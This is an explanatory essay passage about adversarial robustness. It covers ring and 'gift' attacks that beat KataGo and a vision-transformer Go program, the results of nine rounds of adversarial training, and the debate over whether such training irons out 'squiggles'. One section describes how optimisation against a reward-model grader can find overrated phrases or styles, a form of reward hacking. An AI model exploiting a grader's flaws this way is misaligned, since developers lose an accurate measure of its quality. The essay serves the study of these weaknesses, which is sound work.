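To test whether convolution makes Go programs vulnerable to ring attacks, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). A ring attack still beat it in 78 per cent of games. This counts against convolution as the cause, though rings may still be too rare to learn from, and a transformer could also learn a way of counting that fails on them.

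If Wu is right, the running count is a proxy. It predicts which groups are safe in ordinary play, but strong human players don't use it. Unlike the faint patterns in photographs, it could be replaced by a better feature. Removing a faint pattern from an image classifier may discard real evidence, whereas a correct count of liberties is at least as informative as a faulty one. Tseng and colleagues likewise point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. Rings are also rare, which resembles the part of the fragility explanation in which training leaves errors uncorrected on inputs that almost never appear.

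The attack's transfer to other programs doesn't settle which explanation fits better. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. For comparison, one of the researchers calculated in the same discussion as Wu that a player with a 3.5 per cent chance of beating the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world. The programs therefore share the weakness, but this may be because they all learned a similar count or because they all trained on games with few rings.

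A relabelling experiment could help test whether the explanation applies to Go. An experimenter would take positions containing a disputed group, randomly label each group "safe" or "doomed", and rearrange stones until KataGo's evaluation matched the label, without changing the group's real status. If a new network trained on these positions then judged ordinary groups correctly, that would suggest the edits had altered a generally useful count. The network might instead learn only that rings are safe, in which case it would have learned nothing about ordinary Go from the edits. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues ran this experiment.

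### Retraining against the ring attack

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, at first in only 0.08 per cent of its practice games. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions.

They also ran their own adversarial training, alternating between improving the adversary and improving KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary. The table shows how new attacks fared against each defence. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

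| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the programme | 65,536 | 42% |
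| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The protection is partial. The separately trained attack used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program, but it almost stopped working when that program searched further ahead. The final adversary, however, kept winning even against deep search.

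KataGo seems to have added defences against particular rings without learning the general concept. In the nine-round programme, it didn't learn to recognise new variations that people find no harder to handle, such as a ring with a smaller group inside. Forgetting doesn't explain these failures, because KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, provided it had at least 16 visits. This differs from the program that one participant in the 2023 discussion had imagined, which learns to guard against rings in one corner, then forgets this while learning about the next.

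### Graders that reward surface signs

Developers often train one model to score the answers of another. This grader, or reward model, typically learns from people's judgements of which answers are better. If the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer or more confident, the grader may learn to reward length and confidence, and the model trained on its scores may learn to write longer, more confident answers.

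A grader faces a kind of attack even when nobody means any harm, because training searches for answers that score well. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs can still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the grader wildly overrates. A check of 1,000 ordinary answers would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. But if a developer generates 50,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one will contain the phrase, and the developer will probably end up keeping such an answer.

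The phrase could be a quirk of one grader or a sign of quality that the search has overused. To tell these apart, an experimenter could randomly assign high and low marks to answers, then edit each answer's style, but not its content, until the grader gives it the assigned mark. If a new grader trained on the edited answers and their assigned marks ranked ordinary answers much as people do, this would show that style predicts people's ratings.

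Even that result would need careful interpretation, because style may have swayed the raters too. If so, the grader would have learned what the raters rewarded, and the mistake would be using their ratings as a measure of quality. Testing the new grader on mathematics problems with known answers would help to distinguish this possibility from the proxy-feature explanation. Without such results, the proxy-feature explanation applies to graders only by analogy.

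### Can training iron out the squiggles?

The essay's title comes from a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human labels to learn boundaries full of "weird squiggles", where inputs that look typical to the network get an answer nobody intended. He doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably work.

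*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously favours Christiano. It cites a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues adversarially trained on handwritten digits. Attacks on it became effective only at an L2 length of about 4, where they made changes that people would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. The essay also relies on Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations made with robust networks change what people see. If an attack has to change an image's meaning to succeed, the network's boundary must be close to the human one, at least in the directions the attack explored.

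In the discussion below the essay, one critic replied that adversarial training treats the symptoms, because it makes a network rely less on certain features but the network still learns differently from people. It also requires developers to specify which changes an attacker can make and what the right answer is after each change. For photographs, a small limit on how much each pixel can change roughly meets both requirements. Nobody has an equivalent for judging the plans of a powerful AI system, and the people asked to label such plans may have blind spots of their own.

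Another participant argued that larger models differ less from people. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, a very large vision transformer classified it by shape 87 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people do. The critic suspected that this result came from deliberate changes to the model and its training rather than from size alone.

Later work on images partly supports both sides. Robust accuracy rises with larger models and more data, as Christiano expected, but Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that it will level off well short of perfect. Reznik and colleagues also found images showing that robust networks' boundaries still differ from people's in some places.

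Go is a harder case for the optimists. Its rules determine the right answer and which moves an attacker can make, so the critic's worry about labels doesn't apply, yet nine rounds of adversarial training still didn't teach KataGo to handle ring-shaped groups of stones in general.

But KataGo met far fewer kinds of attack than an image classifier does in adversarial training, because the nine-round programme used only a handful of adversaries and each tended to repeat one strategy. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks, or training methods that discover such strategies automatically, might succeed where theirs failed. If a program trained on a very wide variety of rings still lost to a slightly different one, that would be much stronger evidence that the training only blocks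 particular attacks without removing their cause.
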